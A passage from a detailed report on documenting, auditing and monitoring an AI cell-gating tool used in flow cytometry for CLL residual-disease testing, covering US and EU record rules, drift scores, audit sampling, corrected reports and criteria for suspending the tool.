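A reviewer's reason for a change is worth recording when the change turns a positive into a negative or the reverse, names a different disease, or moves the amount of disease across a reporting threshold. Reviewers don't need to explain every event they move. At Mayo's rate of positive and negative reversals, they would write about 300 explanations a year, which would take two and a half hours of typing at 30 seconds each. Reasons written the same day can also help reviewers defend their overrides in a lawsuit.

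### The procedure manual, the case record and the report

This information belongs in three documents. The procedure manual describes how the laboratory does the test, the case record shows what happened to one sample, and the report gives the clinician the result. The table summarizes the US position, based mainly on CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), which contains the CLIA rules and guidance for inspectors on applying them.

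| Document | Required | Recommended | Left to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure manual | The steps of the test, its limitations, and what to do if the system fails | An assessment of what could go wrong with a new method | Whether to name the software version |
| Case record | The specimen's identity, the dates of testing, and who performed it | The gates behind the reported result | Whether to record the reviewer's reasons |
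| Report | The test, the result, the date and the laboratory | Software names and versions, but only for genetic tests | Whether to mention AI, unless state law requires it |

The role statement belongs in the procedure manual. eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires the laboratory director to approve, sign and date every change to a procedure before staff use it, and CMS does not let the director delegate this. If the procedure names "network version 2.3", the director must therefore sign a change before staff switch to version 2.4, whereas a vendor could update software identified only as "the network" without any change to the manual.

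The laboratory must also keep each discontinued procedure for two years, with the dates of its first and last use. If the procedures name the software version, these dates provide a rough version log. A proper log should also include the time of each switch, because either version could have analyzed that day's cases. It should include what changed, who approved the change and which test files the new version passed.

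CLIA does not explicitly require any of this for software. It defines a test system as the instructions, instruments, equipment, reagents and supplies that produce a result. A workgroup report published by CDC (2024) proposed adding the algorithm to that definition, which would make it harder to treat a new model as a minor update.

The College of American Pathologists' (CAP) accreditation checklists come closer to covering AI, although *CAP Accreditation Checklists* (2025) lists no separate checklist for it. The relevant requirements are mostly in the Laboratory General, All Common and Flow Cytometry checklists. A new one, GEN.20315, calls for laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks before problems occur. According to Newitt's *2025 checklist* (2026), CAP has designated it "phase zero", meaning that CAP is collecting data on the requirement but not yet using it to decide accreditation.

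Before launch, a laboratory can still use GEN.20315 to list the ways its records could fail, such as overwritten labels, an unlogged update or a shared password. CAP committee members told Newitt that a simple approach is acceptable, even a conversation at a daily staff meeting. For AI records, a page of notes is better because an auditor can inspect it.

CAP requirement GEN.20450, in place since 2016, requires that when an entry in the case record is corrected, the original remains visible or retrievable, along with who changed it and when. The requirement covers intermediate results and worksheets. It does not mention AI, but AI labels that a technologist corrects before reaching a result very likely count as intermediate results. Another requirement, GEN.43800, as quoted by the software vendor Data Innovations, calls for a system that identifies everyone who enters or modifies patient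 data, so a laboratory whose staff share a login would meet neither requirement.

CMS's guidance is less clear about whether laboratories should keep the AI's original labels. It advises them to keep the gates they used to obtain the reported result, and a corrected file would satisfy that advice. But it also tells inspectors to ask whether the laboratory keeps original work records instead of edited ones. A laboratory that overwrites the AI's labels would have trouble answering yes.

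CLIA requires laboratories to keep test records and most reports for two years, but pathology reports for ten. If a hematopathologist combines the flow result with a bone marrow biopsy in one report, the laboratory could keep that report for eight years longer than the flow data behind it. Some institutions keep data longer than CLIA requires, and the University of Missouri System's *Images, Photographs, Plots and Histograms* (2023) sets a 25-year period for gated flow cytometry plots. CLL patients often have repeat tests for years, so it makes sense to keep the raw file and the AI's labels at least as long as the report.

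The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and will require developers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people trace malfunctions and monitor the system, but they need not include a reviewer's reasons. Six months is also too short for a disease that physicians follow for years. A laboratory that relied on these logs alone would meet the Act's logging requirement but be unable to investigate an old case.

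CAP's 2025 checklists require a report to identify where a remote review took place, by address or by a code, according to Newitt (2026). A pathologist working at home can use a code to keep the address private. If the remote site has its own CLIA certificate, it counts as a separate laboratory, and CLIA forbids the referring laboratory to revise the results it receives from that site. A hospital that disagrees with such a result should record its objection and ask the other laboratory for a corrected report.

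### Telling clinicians and patients

CLIA does not require a report to mention AI. Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The EU's AI Act requires organizations to tell people when some high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but that duty does not cover diagnostic products regulated under the IVDR.

ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026) argues that clinicians should understand the intended use, performance and limitations of any AI that influences patient care, though not every technical detail. For example, an oncologist who knows that the software can miss CD5-negative disease has a reason to call the laboratory when a patient's lymph nodes are growing despite a negative result. CLIA already requires laboratories to tell clients about changes that affect results or their interpretation, and CMS tells inspectors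 to ask how laboratories communicate interpretation software updates.

The objections to disclosing AI assistance are good ones against a bare "AI-assisted" label, but much weaker against a short statement of what the software did, who checked it and where it is unreliable. One objection is that laboratories don't normally list the software that draws their plots, and the hematopathologist is responsible for the diagnosis either way. Another is that the label could lead a clinician to doubt a sound result or trust a weak one, or could look like an attempt to shift the blame.

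Patients have less use for the technical limitations, and they usually cannot choose manual gating instead. That is a reason not to ask for their consent to each analysis, but it is a poor reason to keep the use of AI from them. Many will read the report themselves, and a patient who first hears about the AI after it has failed may reasonably feel misled. The same statement can serve both readers if it is plain enough:

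> Laboratory software (version 2.3) sorted the cells in this sample. A technologist checked and corrected its work, and the hematopathologist who signed this report reviewed the B-cell plots. The software can miss B-cell cancers that lack the marker CD5. Please call the laboratory if this result does not fit the patient's condition.

The version number helps a hospital that has only the report find out later whether a software fault could have affected that report. The second sentence has to match the laboratory's practice. If hematopathologists open only referred cases, the laboratory cannot state that a hematopathologist reviewed the plots in every case.

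### A missed population, recorded line by line

In this invented case, a patient treated for CLL in 2024 has a blood test for MRD on March 3, 2026. The original CLL cells carried CD5 and lambda.

| Time | Entered by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | Cytometer 2 | Saved the raw file as read-only: 1,000,000 events, reagent lot 118. |
| 9:20 | Network, version 2.3 | Saved labels in a separate file: 4 CLL events and 6,200 normal B cells. AI-only result: negative (cutoff 20). No drift alert. |
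| 9:31 | J.M., technologist | Opened all B-cell plots. Moved 1,450 events from "normal B cell" to "abnormal B cell, not CLL". Reason: one tight cluster, kappa only, no CD5 or CD200. |
| 9:36 | J.M., technologist | Removed the 4 CLL labels. Reason: scattered events, no cluster. Referred the case. |
| 11:10 | T.K., hematopathologist | Reviewed the whole file and agreed with both changes. Compared the cluster with the 2024 diagnosis: the original CLL carried lambda, so this is a different population. Ordered a second panel. |
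| 11:25 | T.K., hematopathologist | Called the oncologist. |
| 11:40 | T.K., hematopathologist | Signed the report: no residual CLL found; a separate abnormal B-cell population, 0.145% of events; further tests to follow. |

If the laboratory recorded only whether each result was positive or negative for CLL, this case would count as a success for the AI, because neither the network nor the reviewers found CLL. But the network labeled 1,450 abnormal cells as normal. This serious error is visible only because the record keeps the original labels and has a category for abnormal cells that are not CLL.

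The clinician does not need this history, because J.M. and T.K. corrected the error before the report went out. The report should describe the abnormal cells and the tests under way, and include the usual statement about the software.

A poor record of the same case might read:

> March 3. AI-assisted analysis, reviewed, gates adjusted. No residual CLL. Abnormal B cells 0.145%. T.K.

The note is accurate, but a reader would probably assume that the AI found the abnormal cells. "Gates adjusted" could mean that someone removed four stray events or found a possible lymphoma. The note doesn't mention J.M., who found the cells, so the laboratory could not learn how they were found or use the case to train others. It also omits the software version, so if version 2.3 has a fault, this case will not help anyone discover it.

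### When a fault comes to light later

Suppose that by March 30 the laboratory has logged three corrections like this one, all since it installed version 2.3 on February 2. It runs the previous version, 2.2, on the three raw files, and that version marks the cells as abnormal. The update has probably introduced a fault, and other patients may have received wrong reports.

CLIA has a rule for a similar problem. When a test's control samples fail, the laboratory must re-evaluate every patient result since the controls last passed. The rule was not written with neural networks in mind, but the same reasoning applies. The laboratory should go back to the last date on which it has evidence that the software handled such cases correctly. Here that is February 2, and at Mayo's volume about 230 patients have had tests since then. The search could go as follows:

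1. Stop using version 2.3 and return to version 2.2 or manual gating.
2. Use the version log and the case records to list every file that version 2.3 labeled. Include the positive cases, because a patient with CLL can have a second cancer that nobody noticed.
3. Run version 2.2 on all of these files, which takes about 46 minutes at 12 seconds each. A technologist then examines every file on which the two versions disagree.
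4. Gate the negative cases by hand, in case version 2.2 has some of the same weakness. If 46% are negative, as at Mayo, this means about 107 files and 19 hours of work. Start with patients whose oncologists planned to stop treatment.
5. Have a hematopathologist review every result that changes.

Other faults, such as the laser failures on two of ARUP's cytometers, affect cases from particular instruments and dates, so the case record should name the cytometer. A laboratory that had not recorded software versions would have to recheck every case since its last validation.

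If a laboratory reports a wrong result, CLIA requires it to promptly notify the clinician who ordered the test and anyone else using the result, then issue a report clearly marked as corrected and keep both the original and the corrected version.

The College of American Pathologists' *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016) distinguishes an addendum, which adds information and leaves the original text unchanged, from an amendment, which changes the diagnosis or other content. A newly discovered lymphoma calls for an amendment, because an addendum would leave the wrong diagnosis at the top of the report. If the recheck confirms the original result, a note in the case record is enough, unless the laboratory has already warned the clinician, in which case it should send an addendum.

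A corrected report for another patient in this example might read:

> CORRECTED REPORT, April 2, 2026. This replaces our report of February 20.
> Original result: no abnormal B cells found.
> Corrected result: abnormal B cells without CD5, 0.03% of events.
> Reason: our software labeled these cells normal, and our staff missed the error on review. We called Dr. Lee with the corrected result on April 2.

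The reason includes both failures because a technologist and a hematopathologist had approved the original result. Blaming only the software would be inaccurate and would suggest that the laboratory needed only a new version of it.

If the laboratory bought the software and the error may have contributed to a death or serious injury, CMS expects the laboratory to report the event to the FDA within 10 days of learning of it. It is less clear whether this applies to a network built in house, because the Texas court held that laboratory-developed tests are not devices.

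## Auditing the AI and the reviewers after launch

A laboratory can correct wrong reports only if it notices a problem. Validation covers one period, and ADLM's *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* points out that even an AI model that never changes can become less accurate as cytometers age or the patient population changes. ADLM wants laboratories to monitor AI much as they monitor other tests, with routine quality control and proficiency testing. The reviewers need monitoring too, because they can accept the AI's mistakes or add their own.

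Mayo has published the most detailed monitoring program for AI in flow cytometry. It has four parts: a daily test file, a drift score for every sample, a log of corrections, and a second reading of some negative cases.

### The daily test file

At the start of a shift, each person who uses the network runs a prepared file through the whole workflow. The network labels the events, the user completes the review step and saves the file, and the software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one label almost certainly changes the hash. Seheult and colleagues recorded the correct hash during validation, so a mismatch means that the script, the workstation or the local software settings have changed. The user can then look for the cause before opening a patient's file.

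This check takes little effort and would probably expose an old network version left on one workstation. But the input is the same every day, so the check cannot detect a weak laser or a bad reagent lot. It doesn't test the reviewer's judgment either, because the hash matches only if the user saves exactly the same labels each time. To test the cytometer as well, a laboratory could run preserved control cells on each instrument and have the network label them.

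### How the drift score works

To calculate the drift score, the software puts the measurements from its random sample of 10,000 events on a common scale. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training data vary most. Mayo keeps only enough directions to capture about 65% of the variation. The software rebuilds each event from those directions and measures how far the result is from the original.

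Suppose two markers nearly always rise and fall together in the training data, and PCA keeps only that shared direction. A cell that measures 2 on both markers fits the pattern, so the software rebuilds it as (2, 2) with no error. A cell that measures 2 on one marker and −2 on the other does not fit. The software rebuilds it as (0, 0), and the error is

√(2² + 2²) = 2.8.

This method can detect unusual combinations of markers even when each marker looks normal by itself. NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection*, the documentation for a monitoring program that uses the same steps, shows this with artificial data. Two measurements that used to rise together start to move in opposite directions, while the range and spread of each stay the same. Checks on one measurement at a time miss the shift, but the reconstruction error changes clearly.

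A low error does not prove that a cell resembles the training data. In this example, a cell at (10, 10) could be far brighter than any cell in the training data, yet the software would rebuild it perfectly because it lies in the expected direction.

NannyML averages the errors into one score, which makes small populations very hard to detect. Mayo raises an alert when a score is more than three standard deviations from the training mean. The limits are about 0.41 and 1.76, which imply a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If Mayo also averages the errors, and each abnormal cell's error is 3 units larger than a typical cell's, abnormal cells would have to make up about 22% of the events to push an average file over the upper limit.

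The score also depends only on the measurements, so if experts changed which cells they count as CLL, the network's labels could become wrong while the score stayed the same.

### One strange file or a failing cytometer

An alert on a single file usually means that the patient is unusual, whereas drift is a change across many files. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes drift detection as testing whether a whole batch of new data comes from the same distribution as the training data.

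Mayo therefore has a separate rule for drift, which is met when at least five samples from the same day fall outside the limits, all on the same side. No day met this rule in the first six months, which Seheult and colleagues took as a sign of a stable process.

The rule is not very reassuring because it is so hard to trigger. The laboratory handles only six or seven of these cases per working day, and nearly all of them would have to be far outside the normal range to trigger it. If two cytometers shared the work equally, a fault in one would affect only three or four cases a day and could not trigger the rule.

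A running average would be more sensitive. The average score of 20 cases, about three days' work, should have a standard deviation of about 0.22 ÷ √20 = 0.05, so a lasting shift of 0.15 would stand out. A typical single file has to shift by 0.67 to cross the limit. The laboratory should calculate the average separately for each cytometer, because normal scores from one could mask a fault in the other.

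The laboratory should also track the brightness of each marker, because staff can see a marker dim the same day, whereas they can't calculate accuracy until reports are signed. When ARUP's AML triage tool became less accurate in May 2024, Zuromski and colleagues compared its weekly performance with the average signal from several markers. The signals from CD33, CD34, CD45 and CD117 had all fallen, but only the fall in CD45 correlated with the loss of accuracy. This doesn't prove that CD45 was the cause, but it is a reason to watch that signal most closely.

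More elaborate drift detectors are available, but they may not be worth the trouble yet. *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process* reviews attempts to use machine learning to detect drift in blood-clotting tests. It reports that the published gains vary widely with the data and the local patients, and that few prospective studies have covered several centers.

### Whether the alerts caught the missed cases

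Among the 874 routine cases, there were 26 drift alerts (3%), all above the upper limit, and the network missed 13 positive cases. Seheult and colleagues did not publish how many of those 13 had alerts, but the categories set a maximum for that number.

| Type of case | Alerts | Drift scores | Missed by the AI | Missed cases that could have had an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLL making up more than 40% of cells | 17 | 1.85–3.99 | 0 | 0 |
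| CD5-negative B-cell disorder | 4 | 1.92–2.95 | 5 | At most 4 |
| Mantle cell lymphoma | 3 | 1.78–2.51 | Up to 7, together with the next row | At most 3 |
| Atypical immunophenotype | 2 | 1.79–1.84 | Up to 7, together with the previous row | At most 2 |
| Typical CLL with 17 events | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | | 13 | At most 9 |

At least four of the 13 missed cases therefore had no alert, and the number could be much higher. Two-thirds of the alerts came from patients with so much CLL that a reviewer could hardly overlook it. The two alerts for atypical immunophenotypes barely exceeded the limit of 1.76, so similar cases with slightly fewer abnormal cells might not have triggered an alert.

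The alerts are still useful because nine of them marked cases for which the network had little or no training. But reviewers should check files without an alert just as carefully. Mayo logs both the alerts and the corrections, so it could match them case by case and count the misses that had triggered an alert. Any laboratory that uses a drift score should make this comparison before relying on the score.

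### When the reviewer accepts a wrong answer

Mayo's live dashboard gets its error rates from the correction log, which compares the network's original labels with those the technologist saved. This monitoring is efficient because it uses work the technologists already do. It can reveal a new type of error within days, especially if the false alarm rate rises.

However, the log counts any miss that the technologist accepts as a correct negative, which distorts the AI's measured accuracy.

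Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the AI misses 10 of them, so its true sensitivity is 90%. If a careful reviewer finds eight of those 10, the log contains 98 known cancers and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 90 ÷ 98 = 92%. If a careless reviewer finds only two, it appears to be 90 ÷ 92 = 98%. Worse review therefore makes the AI look more sensitive. In both cases, the reviewed results appear to include every cancer, because the log doesn't count the cancers that both the AI and the reviewer missed.

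A rise in sensitivity on the dashboard could therefore mean that the model has improved, the cases have become easier, or reviewers have stopped checking the results carefully. Mayo's figure of 97% is ambiguous in the same way.

Event-level accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because missing all 20 cancer cells in a million events barely changes it. The laboratory should put missed patients and missed populations at the top of its dashboard.

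ARUP compares its tool's flags with the diagnoses in signed reports. Staff still review unflagged cases as usual, so the reports are a more independent standard than labels the AI proposed first. A model extracts the diagnoses from the report text, and residents, fellows or medical directors can correct its output. The dashboard shows the report text beside each result so that a hematopathologist can spot a wrong label, and corrections appear within 12 hours.

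Even with a good standard, small numbers make short-term trends hard to interpret. ARUP sees fewer than 50 AML cases in a typical month. If the true sensitivity is 69%, the sensitivity measured on 40 cases could range from about 55% to 83% by chance. The weekly figures on the dashboard vary even more. A laboratory should plot them to catch a sudden, large drop, but it needs several months of data to detect a modest decline.

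Zuromski and colleagues also compared the tool's accuracy across age, sex and race. It was at least 95% in every group, and they concluded that the tool had no hidden demographic bias. This conclusion is too strong, because AML is so rare at ARUP that even a tool that never flagged anyone would be about 97% accurate. Race was also missing for 47% of patients. Comparing sensitivity between groups would be a better test, though it might take years to collect enough AML cases.

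### What re-reading 84 negatives can show

Mayo rereads a sample of negative cases to find errors that the correction log cannot show. The laboratory reports about 74 negatives a month, or 444 in six months. Each month, it randomly selects 14 for a second reading by senior staff who took no part in the original review, for a total of 84 every six months. If more than one of the 84 is wrong, the laboratory begins a full investigation. This method, called acceptance sampling, comes from manufacturing, where inspectors test part of a batch to decide whether to accept all of it.

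Mayo wanted to be confident that at least 95% of its negatives were right. With 444 cases, 23 is the smallest number of errors that would break that standard. Suppose exactly 23 are wrong and 421 are right. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n, the chances of finding no errors and exactly one error are

P(0) = C(421, 84) ÷ C(444, 84) = 0.7%

P(1) = 23 × C(421, 83) ÷ C(444, 84) = 4.0%.

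The laboratory passes in either case, so its chance of passing is 4.7%. The claim of 95% confidence means that if the negatives fell short of the standard, the laboratory would fail the audit at least 95% of the time.

The plan is much less likely to detect smaller problems.

| Wrong negatives among 444 | Error rate | Chance of passing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 84% | 16% |
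| 9 | 2.0% | 47% | 53% |
| 13 | 2.9% | 26% | 74% |
| 18 | 4.1% | 11% | 89% |
| 23 | 5.2% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

At an error rate of 2%, the audit is only slightly better than chance. A laboratory with 20 missed cases would still pass about 8% of the time.

The laboratory passed the first round with one error. That result gives a best estimate of about five wrong negatives in the six months, but it is compatible with as many as 22. If the AI had also missed all 22, its sensitivity in routine use would have been about 93%, not 97%.

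The plan can also trigger an investigation when nothing has changed. If five negatives are wrong in every round, the laboratory will find at least two of them in about one round in four, so an investigation in the second round would not prove that the service had become worse.

These calculations assume that the second readers recognize every error. If they recognized only 70%, a laboratory with 23 wrong negatives would pass about 17% of the time instead of 4.7%. The second readers also know that the first reader called every case negative, so they may expect to find nothing. Mixing in some positive files would reduce this problem.

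A larger sample would give a stronger guarantee. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of the 444 negatives are right, the laboratory would have to re-read 200 of them and find no errors. Re-reading them by hand would take 35 hours every six months, compared with about 15 hours for 84 cases. The laboratory would also fail this test 45% of the time if only one of the 444 were wrong.

Combining rounds would improve the estimate with less extra work. If the second round also found one error, the laboratory would have two errors in 168 cases from a year's 888 negatives. The upper limit on the error rate would fall from about 5% to 3.4%, as long as the process had stayed the same. The laboratory should still examine each round separately, because the combined result could hide a decline in the second half of the year.

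Mayo analyzes the results at the end of each six-month cycle. Acting as soon as the second error appears would be better, since waiting could leave more patients with wrong reports. Even the first error, which the audit allows, needs a corrected report and an explanation.

### Better ways to re-read cases

The rules for cervical smears are a useful model because a reader of those smears can also easily overlook a few abnormal cells among many normal ones. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a laboratory to re-read at least 10% of the smears that its staff call negative. The sample must include both random cases and cases from patients with a higher risk of cancer, and the laboratory must complete the second reading before it reports the result.

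Mayo re-reads a larger share, about 19%, but only after reporting the cases. Fourteen cases a month is less than one per working day, so a laboratory could easily re-read them before release. Software could select cases at random as the first reader finishes them, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be re-read. This would delay few patients' reports and would let the laboratory correct errors before release as well as count them.

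If the laboratory adds higher-risk negatives, it has to count them separately from the random sample.

The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) supports much of this. Its two strong recommendations are that pathologists develop procedures for reviewing cases and carry out the reviews in time to benefit patients. A review is timely under its definition if the pathologist finishes it and makes any necessary change to the diagnosis before treatment begins. For an MRD test, that means before an oncologist decides to stop or continue a drug.

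Under the guideline, the ideal second reader is independent and at least as expert as the first. A senior technologist can therefore audit another technologist's gates, but a hematopathologist's interpretation needs a second hematopathologist. To be independent, the second reader cannot start from the first reader's corrected file.

The guideline covers anatomic pathology, which the College of American Pathologists defines here as the interpretation of tissue, cytology and autopsy samples. It applies directly to a hematopathologist's interpretation of a bone marrow biopsy, but only by analogy to a flow cytometry file. The error rates in its supporting evidence range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the cases and the type of review, so a laboratory should not use them as a target for flow cytometry. The panel looked for evidence on whether AI reduces errors, but none of the six statements in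 the College's summary mentions AI.

The guideline's advice on disagreement does carry over well. When readers often disagree, it suggests consensus meetings, shared criteria and sets of reference cases. It also favors categories based on clinically important thresholds. If the threshold for residual disease is 0.01%, two readers who report 0.008% and 0.012% need to settle their difference, but two who report 0.03% and 0.05% may not.

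### Planted cases

Re-reading finds an error only if the second reader is right. Planted errors avoid this problem because the laboratory already knows the answers, so it should keep using them after launch. They can also help the laboratory set a minimum review time.

The laboratory could add five such files a month to the ordinary queue, under invented patient names. At 4.2 minutes each, reviewing them would take about four hours a year. If reviewers caught all 60 in a year, their true failure rate for cases like these would probably be below 5%. The laboratory should keep changing the files, since staff will soon recognize repeats. The software must prevent a planted result from reaching a real patient's record or bill.

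Results from planted cases don't measure how many patients have had wrong reports, because the laboratory chose the cases for their difficulty. The cases also cover only errors that someone has thought of. For example, a laboratory that plants CD5-negative lymphomas will learn little about how reviewers handle the effects of a new drug.

Staff should know that the laboratory plants cases, even if they don't know which ones. The College's guideline calls for a psychologically safe environment for second reviews, and reviewers of planted cases need the same. If one missed case leads to punishment, reviewers may refer every doubtful file and hide their mistakes.

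### Override rates by reviewer

The cervical smear rules require laboratories to compare each reader's results with the laboratory's overall figures and to document the reasons for any discrepancy. A flow cytometry laboratory can do the same with each reviewer's rate of overriding the AI, at almost no cost.

The comparison works best for false positives. If five technologists had shared Mayo's 874 cases equally, each would have had about 81 negative cases and corrected a false positive in about 33 of them, or 41%. An individual's rate would usually fall between about 30% and 52% by chance alone. A technologist with a rate of 20% might be accepting false positives, while one with a rate of 65% might be dismissing real cancers. Their rates could also differ because their cases did, so a supervisor should have both technologists read the same files before drawing a conclusion.

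Reviewers found 13 missed cancers in six months, or 2.6 per technologist, which is too few to compare the technologists with each other. Even if all five were equally careful, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of them found none. Rewarding a high override rate would also encourage needless changes.

The smear rules also limit each reader's workload. No one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader, based partly on re-reads of slides they called negative, and reassess it at least every six months. The regulation also forbids using the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. No such limit applies to AI-assisted flow cytometry, but laboratories could sensibly choose to base each person's workload on their audited accuracy.

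### Genetics, relapse and outside tests

Other evidence about the patient can expose an error that the AI and every reader made. When a laboratory finds a serious abnormality or cancer on a Pap smear, federal rules require it to review that patient's available negative smears from the previous five years. A flow cytometry laboratory could likewise review a patient's old files when CLL returns or another lymphoma appears. CLIA already requires laboratories to have a way to identify results that seem inconsistent with the patient's diagnosis or clinical data.

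Relapse is an ambiguous signal because the earlier negative result may have been correct. A patient can have too few cancer cells for the test to detect and still relapse two years later. A reader who knows about the relapse may see cancer in a doubtful cluster, so the laboratory should mix the old file with files from patients who stayed well. Above all, relapse often comes too late to reveal a fault in the current software.

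Genetic tests give an answer sooner. If a sensitive molecular test finds CLL in a sample that the laboratory called negative, someone should re-read the file the same week. But physicians don't order such tests for everyone and may order them mainly for patients they already worry about, so the comparison can reveal individual errors but not a reliable overall error rate unless the laboratory also tests a random selection of cases.

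Proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends the laboratory samples without revealing the answers, is the most independent check. Flow cytometry for leukemia is not on the federal list of regulated tests. For tests not on that list, eCFR's *Standard* requires a laboratory to verify accuracy at least twice a year, using either an outside program or another method.

CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* forbids laboratories from giving outside proficiency samples extra attention. Staff must test them in the same way, and the same number of times, as patients' samples. If the AI normally labels the file and a technologist corrects it, the proficiency sample must go through the same process. Gating it carefully by hand instead would not test that process. CMS also bars laboratories from referring these samples to another laboratory, so a laboratory that sends its files to an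 outside company for AI labeling should ask its accreditor how to handle proficiency samples.

An outside test usually covers only a few samples, so it can detect a badly flawed process but can't reliably measure a 2% error rate. It also checks only the final result, so it doesn't show whether an error came from the AI or the reviewer. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* calls for new outside programs designed for AI. For flow cytometry, such a program would have to send cells instead of data files, so that each laboratory could stain them with the same antibodies used to produce its network's training data.

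For a laboratory of Mayo's size, the best use of limited time is to re-read about 170 negatives a year and plant about 60 known cases. This work would take about 34 hours if staff re-read the negatives by hand, or about a fifth of the time the AI saves. Override rates and follow-up are also useful, but neither can replace a test of what reviewers miss.

### When to suspend the tool

At Mayo, more than one error in the re-reading sample leads to an investigation but not automatically to suspension. The published plan has no cutoff for acting on the dashboard. A laboratory should agree on its limits before launch, because it is hard to decide impartially what counts as a serious problem after one has appeared.

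The laboratory can base a limit on its normal variation. Mayo's technologists recovered 13 AI misses in six months, or about two a month. If that rate stayed the same, seven or more in a month would occur by chance only about once in 12 years, so seven in one month would be a good reason to stop. But the laboratory should not set too many limits. Ten monthly checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would together produce about one false alarm a year.

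The numbers in the table suit a service with Mayo's volume and error rates. Other laboratories would need to recalculate them.

| Signal | Likely causes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The daily test file has the wrong hash | Wrong software version, changed settings or a faulty workstation | Suspend the AI on that workstation until the file passes |
| One patient's file has a high drift score | Heavy CLL, another lymphoma or unusual markers | Refer the file to the hematopathologist and keep using the AI |
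| The average drift score moves, or a marker dims, on one cytometer | Weak laser, new reagent lot or a change in sample preparation | Suspend the AI for that cytometer and recheck its recent files |
| Reviewers find seven or more AI misses in a month | Faulty update, new treatment or a change in patients | Suspend the AI and run the files through the previous version |
| Corrections of false positives fall sharply | Better model, easier cases or less careful reviewers | Keep using the AI, but re-read recent cases without showing the first result |
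| One reviewer's override rate differs from the others' | Different cases, poor training or too little time | Have several reviewers read the same files |
| One reviewer misses a planted cancer | Haste, an unclear display or an unfamiliar immunophenotype | Retrain the reviewer and add a second reader for that person's negatives |
| Several reviewers miss the same type of planted cancer | A weakness in the display or the review procedure | Gate that type of case by hand until the procedure changes |
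| Re-reading finds a second wrong negative | A weakness shared by the AI and the reviewers, or chance | Gate all files by hand during the investigation |
| A genetic test contradicts a negative result | Missed cancer, or disease below the detection limit | Re-read the file and suspend the AI if similar cases are likely |

Stopping the AI is not always the right response to missed cancer cells, because the technologist may have made the error. If the saved labels show that the AI marked the cells correctly and the technologist dismissed them, the technologist's work needs attention. If the AI labeled them normal and the technologist agreed, both the AI and the technologist's work need attention.

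How quickly a laboratory suspends the tool should depend on how much manual work the suspension would add. Mayo can suspend first and investigate afterward because manual gating would add little work. ARUP's triage flag is even easier to suspend because every case still gets its usual review. A service that has cut its staff and can no longer gate all its files by hand may feel forced to keep using a tool it no longer trusts, so it should arrange in advance for help from another laboratory.

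*Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* describes continuing uncertainty in health care over who decides when to modify or withdraw an AI tool, so the laboratory should check that its role statement specifies who makes that decision.

Before restarting the AI, the director should confirm that it performs acceptably on the saved validation files and correctly labels the cases that exposed the fault. A retrained network also has to perform well on new cases. Seheult and colleagues consider it unresolved whether retraining can restore a network that has become less accurate over time. CLIA requires laboratories to review whether their corrective actions worked. Laboratories can do this by gating the first 50 files after the restart both with the AI and by hand, which would take about nine extra hours.

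## Deciding whether any case can go without expert review

A laboratory could consider releasing some results without anyone looking at the flow data, but only those the AI calls negative. A positive result can start treatment, and about one in four of the Mayo network's positive calls was wrong.

The published evidence does not yet justify releasing any leukemia or lymphoma test result without expert review. Doing so could become reasonable for groups of patients in whom blood cancer is rare, if laboratories first show how often the AI misses cancer in those groups.

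### The case for release

Alnoor and colleagues describe persistent staff shortages and increasingly complex cases. Confirming normal samples takes up time that experts could spend on difficult ones. It also delays patients' reports, mainly because a four-minute review may have to wait until Monday for someone to do it.

Review may also add little when the AI is rarely wrong. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, human readers confirmed more than 99% of the smears that an AI had called normal. This agreement doesn't prove that the smears were normal, because the readers could have overlooked the same abnormal cells as the AI. But a reviewer who finds one cancer in a thousand cases may stop looking carefully, and the review then takes time while catching almost nothing.

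### The case against

Nearly all the cancers that Mayo's network missed were unusual, so releasing reports without expert review would mostly harm patients whose disease nobody expected. A negative report can also end the search for a cause, and the next sign of disease may be a swollen lymph node months later.

If Mayo had released its network's negative results without review, it would have saved about 30 hours and sent out about 22 wrong reports a year, or about one wrong report for every 80 minutes saved.

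Stopping review would also hide the AI's errors. If nobody reviewed the files that the AI called negative, Mayo's correction log would contain no missed cancers, and the AI's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

### Routine blood counts

Laboratories already release most blood counts without anyone reading them. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* (Roland, Yakimec and colleagues, 2022) describes this process, called autoverification, at Vancouver General Hospital, which runs about 340,000 counts a year. Software checks each result against a list of rules and releases it unless a rule holds it back. In a two-week audit, the software released 97.2% of basic counts and 88.3% of counts with a differential (the breakdown of white cells by type).

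The rules include these:

- If the analyzer suspects blasts or abnormal lymphocytes, the software holds the differential and a technologist examines a smear.
- If an earlier smear showed blasts, the software does the same even when the new sample raises no warning.
- If hemoglobin or platelets have changed too much since a recent test, the software holds all the results.
- If an adult with no earlier result has more than 5.5 billion lymphocytes per liter, a technologist and then a pathologist examine a smear.

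These rules are easy to defend because anyone can read them and the laboratory can test each limit separately. It also helps that a released count is meant only to give the clinician reliable numbers, not to rule out leukemia.

The rules still make mistakes. Roland and colleagues measured workload and cost, not missed disease. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) tested a Thai hospital's autoverification rules on 12,641 past counts. The rules caught 89% of the results that needed a person's attention, but about one in ten of the results they would have released should have been held. A machine learning model caught 95% and held back far fewer good results. Most of the problems were inaccurate differentials, and the overall figures do not show how many samples with blasts either method would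 have released.

### The cervical smear machine

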